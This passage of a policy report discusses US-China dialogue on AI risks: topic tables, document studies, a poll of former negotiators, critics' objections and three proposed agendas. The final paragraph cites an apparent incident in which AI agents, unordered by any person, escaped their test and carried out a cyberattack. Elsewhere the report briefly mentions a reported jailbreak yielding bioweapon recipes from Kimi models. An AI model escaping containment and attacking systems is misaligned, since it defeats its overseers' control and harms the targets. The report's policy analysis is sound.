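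| Emergency preparedness | Whom to call, when, and what a notice contains | The model's identity and the method of an intrusion | A notice reveals an unreleased model | Incident channel agreed in September, with no published triggers |
| Model testing | Who tests, when, and how to make tests reliable | Elicitation methods and unpublished results | A testing method makes the rival's models stronger | Bessent expects an exchange of testing practices |
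| Safety research and funding | Spending rules, published failures, detecting collusion | Methods that also make models more useful | A safety technique adds capability | None announced |
| Verification research | Checks tried on open models and older chips | Advanced chip designs and the security of real sites | Engineers or inspectors learn about chips and buildings | None announced |
| Non-proliferation | DNA screening rules, publication norms, standards for protecting weights | Sequences that screening misses, unrepaired software flaws | An explanation helps someone evade a control | Bessent promised a protocol in May |
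| Prohibitions | Which decisions a human must make | Real warning systems, and how models score against a limit | Defining a breach reveals what models can do | Lima statement of 2024, spoken understanding in Shenzhen |

The governments have not chosen topics only by how safe they are to discuss. Rivals can do much of the research on verification without exposing secrets, yet neither government has announced anything about it. Model testing is riskier, but Bessent has singled it out. The governments' choices also depend on how much they think a topic would reduce serious risks and whether they expect to make progress on it. Two studies tried to assess both factors, but neither rated the danger of leaks.

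### What the two countries' documents have in common

Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, looked for subjects that Americans and Chinese already describe in similar ways. In April 2024 they collected 44 documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American, including government policies, technical standards, company white papers and papers announcing new models. They read each one line by line in its original language and picked out 430 passages about AI risks or ways to govern AI.

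Two authors then independently judged how far the countries agreed on each subject, and resolved their own disagreements by discussion. They rated the overlap strong if most of the material showed a shared understanding, moderate if the countries partly agreed but differed in important respects, and weak if most of the material showed different understandings.

| Overlap | Risks | Ways of governing AI |
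|---|---|---|
| Strong | Unreliable systems; users who know too little about a system | Using AI to improve safety; consulting companies, academics and others |
| Moderate | Dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity; bias; systems that break down in unusual conditions or are hard to explain | Model evaluations; adversarial testing; outside audits; licensing or registration; watermarks |
| Weak | Privacy | Information disclosure; risk assessments; liability; controls on inputs; pilot schemes |

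The strong results are less impressive than they look, because everyone wants AI to be reliable. Countries can also share a concern without agreeing on a remedy. For example, the countries share a concern that users know too little about AI systems, but they overlap only weakly on using information disclosure to govern AI.

Weapons fall under the category of dangerous capabilities, where the overlap was moderate. Siddiqui and colleagues found somewhat more agreement on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons than on the rest of that category, but the evidence on the Chinese side was limited. The Chinese standards committee TC260 mentioned using AI to create chemical or biological weapons in one 2024 draft but removed this from a later one. CAICT's safety tests covered hazardous chemicals as one of more than 20 kinds of forbidden content, alongside gambling and pornography.

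The study also relied on different kinds of sources for each country. Federal executive documents supplied 161 of the 189 American passages, or 85%, many of them from President Biden's 2023 order on AI. Companies supplied 115 of the 241 Chinese passages, or 48%. The study therefore partly compares an American president's order with Chinese companies' white papers. Trump has since revoked the order, and Siddiqui and colleagues could only argue that US policy had changed less between administrations than its language had.

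Some later evidence supports that argument. According to Xiao, the Trump administration issued an executive order and a presidential memorandum in June 2026 that stress the evaluation of frontier models and the malicious use of AI. But a fresh count of documents might well produce different ratings. The study also used no formal measure of whether different readers would label a passage the same way.

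They warn that common ground does not show where dialogue would be most valuable. Their recommendations match each topic to the people best placed to discuss it. The policy-paper version, *Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance* (Siddiqui, Loke and colleagues, 2025), recommends that governments discuss tests for dangerous capabilities and ways to prevent proliferation to non-state actors. Governments and companies would discuss technical standards for reliability, and industry groups would work on ways to label AI-generated content. Track 2 groups would discuss newer ideas, such as registering models or using AI to test other AI. This division also makes sense for preventing leaks, since only governments can authorise a disclosure.

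### What former negotiators expect to work

To find out which topics the US and China could discuss despite their tensions, Kimmel polled seven former US officials who had taken part in official dialogues with China under Obama, Trump or Biden, and six people who work on AI safety or attend Track 2 talks about it. He published the results in September 2026. The respondents rated 12 topics from 1 to 5, first for the chance that a dialogue between governments would make meaningful progress, and then for importance in reducing serious risks from advanced AI. Some of the topics came from the work by Siddiqui and colleagues.

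The former officials and the safety experts broadly agreed that the topics mattered, but the safety experts were more optimistic about the feasibility of nearly every one. The former officials rated only two topics better than 50% for feasibility, which presumably means a score above the midpoint of 3. One was nuclear risk, on which Biden and Xi had already reached an understanding. The other was using new AI models to repair flaws in open-source software. Kimmel added that this repair work might benefit from a statement of principles but would require close cooperation, so the statement may be the only easy part.

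Four topics did best when Kimmel combined feasibility and value:

- AI that helps people make or use chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons;
- biosecurity controls on models;
- risks specific to non-state actors;
- renewed talks on nuclear risk.

The poll is small, and Kimmel found the respondents through his own contacts and their referrals. If he averaged the ratings, one former official changing a 2 to a 4 could raise a topic's score from 2.86 to 3.14, past the midpoint. The former officials' scores are also American guesses about what Beijing would accept.

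Each group could be biased for a different reason. People who think unofficial talks are useless are unlikely to attend them, so the Track 2 respondents were probably already optimists. The former officials have seen many dialogues fail, but mostly on other subjects, and they may have rated nuclear risk highly because talks on it had worked once.

The question also concerned official dialogue, so a low feasibility score is no reason for an unofficial group to avoid a topic, and may be a reason to take it up. If governments are not ready to discuss how to verify limits on AI, researchers can find out in the meantime which methods work. On nuclear risk and software repair, officials will probably want something from an unofficial group that they can use soon.

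### Weapons misuse from public sources

Weapons misuse ranks near the top of the poll. Kimmel attributes the high scores partly to people being able to discuss these threats in technical terms. Technical discussion is also where this topic is most likely to leak sensitive information, since test questions can double as instructions and elicitation methods can help a weapons programme. The two governments share an interest in preventing misuse by terrorists, but their interests do not align on military use by either state.

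Participants can avoid much of this by using only public sources, which cover plenty of recent incidents. Khaleej Times' *Trump, Xi to discuss AI safety* (2026) reports that American security companies said people could trick the Kimi models from China's Moonshot AI into giving recipes for biological weapons. Without repeating the recipes or the trick, participants could discuss who should hear of such a finding first, how quickly the developer should respond, and what anyone can do when people have already downloaded the weights.

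They could also compare what the two countries' tests are for. A test for forbidden content checks whether a model produces something it shouldn't. The American documents that Siddiqui and colleagues read focused more on how much a model adds to what someone could already find on the internet.

Suppose model A answers 100 questions and gives 10 hazardous answers, all of which are in ordinary textbooks, while model B gives only 2, but one of them removes an obstacle that has stopped amateurs before. A test that counts forbidden answers would rank A as more dangerous, but a test that measures how much help a model adds beyond existing sources would rank B higher. Chinese and American experts could agree on which of these to measure without revealing any of the hazardous answers. This would be progress, because otherwise the two governments might both promise to test for weapons risks and mean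 different things.

Experts who discuss only public sources can't establish whether the tests are any good, because that would mean examining the questions, and they can't tell whether the newest closed models have become dangerous. An American and a Chinese expert might agree that every developer must test for biological risks and report the results to its own government, and still not know whether either country's tests would catch a dangerous model. The two governments could discuss the quality of the tests later if they thought the benefit justified some disclosure.

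The public record also reveals more about American laboratories than Chinese ones. Kyle Chan of Brookings told AFP that Chinese laboratories are "scared of revealing things that might hurt their reputation", as Khaleej Times reported. Most of the alarm about misbehaving AI has come from incidents at American laboratories, so a meeting that relied on published incidents would spend most of its time on American failures. Tests of open-weight models partly correct this imbalance.

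### Objections to holding talks

Some American critics doubt that the talks should happen. According to Kimmel, who disagrees with them, they think China has little reason to give anything up in direct talks, and that long negotiations delay changes Beijing would rather avoid. For example, Washington might postpone a new restriction so as not to spoil the next meeting. The critics also point to China's slow and inadequate enforcement of earlier cyber and trade commitments.

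They also have reason to worry about concessions, because a government may make them to secure a successful summit. MacCarthy and Schonander favour talks but rule out the most obvious trade, in which the United States would sell China more powerful chips in return for limits on Chinese open models.

The dialogue doesn't seem to have delayed US measures against China much in its first months. The United States tightened its chip rules just before the Shenzhen summit. It had also considered acting against Chinese open-weight models but held back, which the Center for American Progress attributes to resistance from American technology companies. Officials may have postponed other measures without saying so. Unofficial talks are less useful for stalling, because no government has to wait for their results before acting.

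Kimmel also concedes to the critics that either government may want to talk without acting, whether to add to a summit's list of results, to look responsible, or to hold off binding rules. The meetings of 2026 give this suspicion some support. KJZZ judged that Trump's November trip to Asia produced more agreements to keep talking than concrete changes. For example, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin met and agreed only to continue discussing how to reduce nuclear risks.

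Chris McGuire, now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks the obstacle is the US-China relationship itself. At the September summit, the two countries agreed on little more than a channel and another meeting, and he said this might be close to the most they can manage at present, according to VOA. He thinks the United States is ahead in AI but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which makes cooperation harder. He still thinks talks could build confidence and help each government understand the risks.

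Chan draws a more hopeful conclusion from the American lead, telling AFP that Trump's belief in it gives the president more room to approve the discussions (The Straits Times). The two views are compatible, but they imply that American support could fade if a Chinese company drew level. Trump said in November that he didn't mind guardrails as long as they did not leave the United States "in a deep second position" (Khaleej Times).

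Chinese critics suspect that safety talks are another way to hold their country back. Sun and Zhang (2024), two researchers at the Tsinghua centre, wrote in *AI* that the United States was seeking dialogue while suppressing China's technology sector, and that this greatly reduced China's willingness to cooperate. Kimmel reports that in 2026 Chinese state media accused Washington of confusing AI safety with a geopolitical blockade.

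American writing partly supports this suspicion. McGuire, as quoted by MacCarthy and Schonander, has argued that the dialogue should aim for agreements that "would likely place some constraints on China's development of AI", in return for "modest constraints" on American capabilities. A Chinese reader could reasonably call this containment, even though both countries would agree to limits. MacCarthy and Schonander oppose using safety talks to limit what Chinese models can do.

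China Central Television set out two conditions before the September talks. The first was to separate genuine security threats from technological competition. The second was for the United States to show that any rules apply to its own companies, starting with investigations and third-party audits. The Center for American Progress thought Washington had already largely met the second condition, since several state attorneys general were investigating OpenAI and an Illinois law will require independent audits of frontier models from January 2028. That assessment is generous, because the think tank itself reported that the federal government's framework for frontier models was still secret.

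Exchanging information without bargaining would answer part of each side's complaint, because China could not use the exchange to extract concessions and the United States could not use it to impose limits. MacCarthy and Schonander see the Lima statement as a model. On their reading, Biden and Xi each intended to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons whatever the other did, and their governments negotiated only when and how to say so. This approach works for restraints that a country wants anyway. It would not persuade either government to accept a restraint that would put it at a disadvantage, such as slowing its strongest developers.

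### Three proposed agendas

Between July and September 2026, three institutions proposed agendas for the official dialogue. MacCarthy and Schonander wrote for Brookings, and Xiao works at the Tsinghua centre.

| | MacCarthy and Schonander | Center for American Progress | Xiao |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main subject at the start | Cyberattacks, weapons misuse and unreliable AI | Loss of control and the speed of development | Misuse by non-state actors, beginning with cyberattacks and biology |
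| Urgent contact | Perhaps a promise to call between scheduled meetings | An "AI red phone" | Named emergency contacts in the relevant agencies |
| Regular work | Frequent meetings of government technical experts | A working group of officials, scientists, companies and non-profits | A joint technical working group |
| Limits on AI | Perhaps later, once some trust has returned | Raise the question of pace at once | Voluntary lists of unacceptable cyber activities |
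| Chip controls | Keep them out | Don't let them take up the time | Avoid new restrictions just before a dialogue |

All three propose a way to make contact in an emergency and regular meetings of technical experts, who would also compare how each country tests its models. These aims are modest, and the two governments have partly adopted the first. Sam Bresnick of the Georgetown centre suggested to VOA that the countries could start even more simply, by each explaining how it sees the risks and what it can do about them at home.

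The sources differ on which main subject should come first. Xiao and the Brookings writers begin with misuse, as Kimmel's respondents probably would. The Center for American Progress begins with humans losing control of AI, because it thinks AI may soon develop faster than anyone can manage. It argues that the Chinese Communist Party has a selfish reason to listen, since a rogue AI that caused chaos across China could threaten the party's rule.

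On 8 September, Bessent had dismissed a pause, saying the Chinese would not pause either. The think tank hoped Chinese cooperation might change his mind. It asked for five results from the September talks. The governments soon delivered one, the emergency line, and part of another, a date for the next meeting. The text that *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* quotes contains no definition of a security threat and no promise to publish research.

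The promise to publish would deliberately send technical knowledge to the rival. The Center for American Progress wants both countries to publish their latest research on alignment, which aims to make AI do what its users intend, and on controlling models. It would accept some American publication even if China published nothing, because safer Chinese models would also protect Americans. This argument is persuasive for methods that only restrain a model, but some alignment methods, such as training on human feedback, also make a model more useful, and the think tank makes no exception for them. An unofficial group could sort already published methods into these two kinds and suggest a narrower promise to governments.

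Xiao thinks that protecting children and helping workers whose jobs change may be the least politically sensitive topics, and so the easiest way for the governments to show goodwill, though she considers a different subject the most promising. George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group made a similar argument about the wider relationship. He told Ng that farm trade is easier to advance than AI or chip controls, and that starting with something easy can build trust.

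The benefit is uncertain, because trust built on child protection may not carry over to questions about hacking. But such topics have few downsides, and China may expect a broader agenda anyway. In Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), the foreign ministry said the two countries should work together to promote AI's development and improve its governance. American officials most want to avoid joint work on development, so talks about schools or jobs might give China the broader discussion it asked for without making its models stronger.

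Xiao also points out that Beijing has not published an agenda, which leaves Americans to propose most of the topics. Unofficial meetings could help Chinese experts propose their own. Sun and Zhang suggested that governments authorise Track 2 groups to clarify aims before each official round and review the results afterwards.

An unofficial group can cover both misuse and loss of control at its first meeting by discussing the Hugging Face intrusion. The published reports describe a cyberattack that no person ordered, so the case suits all three agendas. American and Chinese experts could read the reports beforehand and discuss when OpenAI should have warned others, whom it should have called, and which controls might have kept the agents inside their test.
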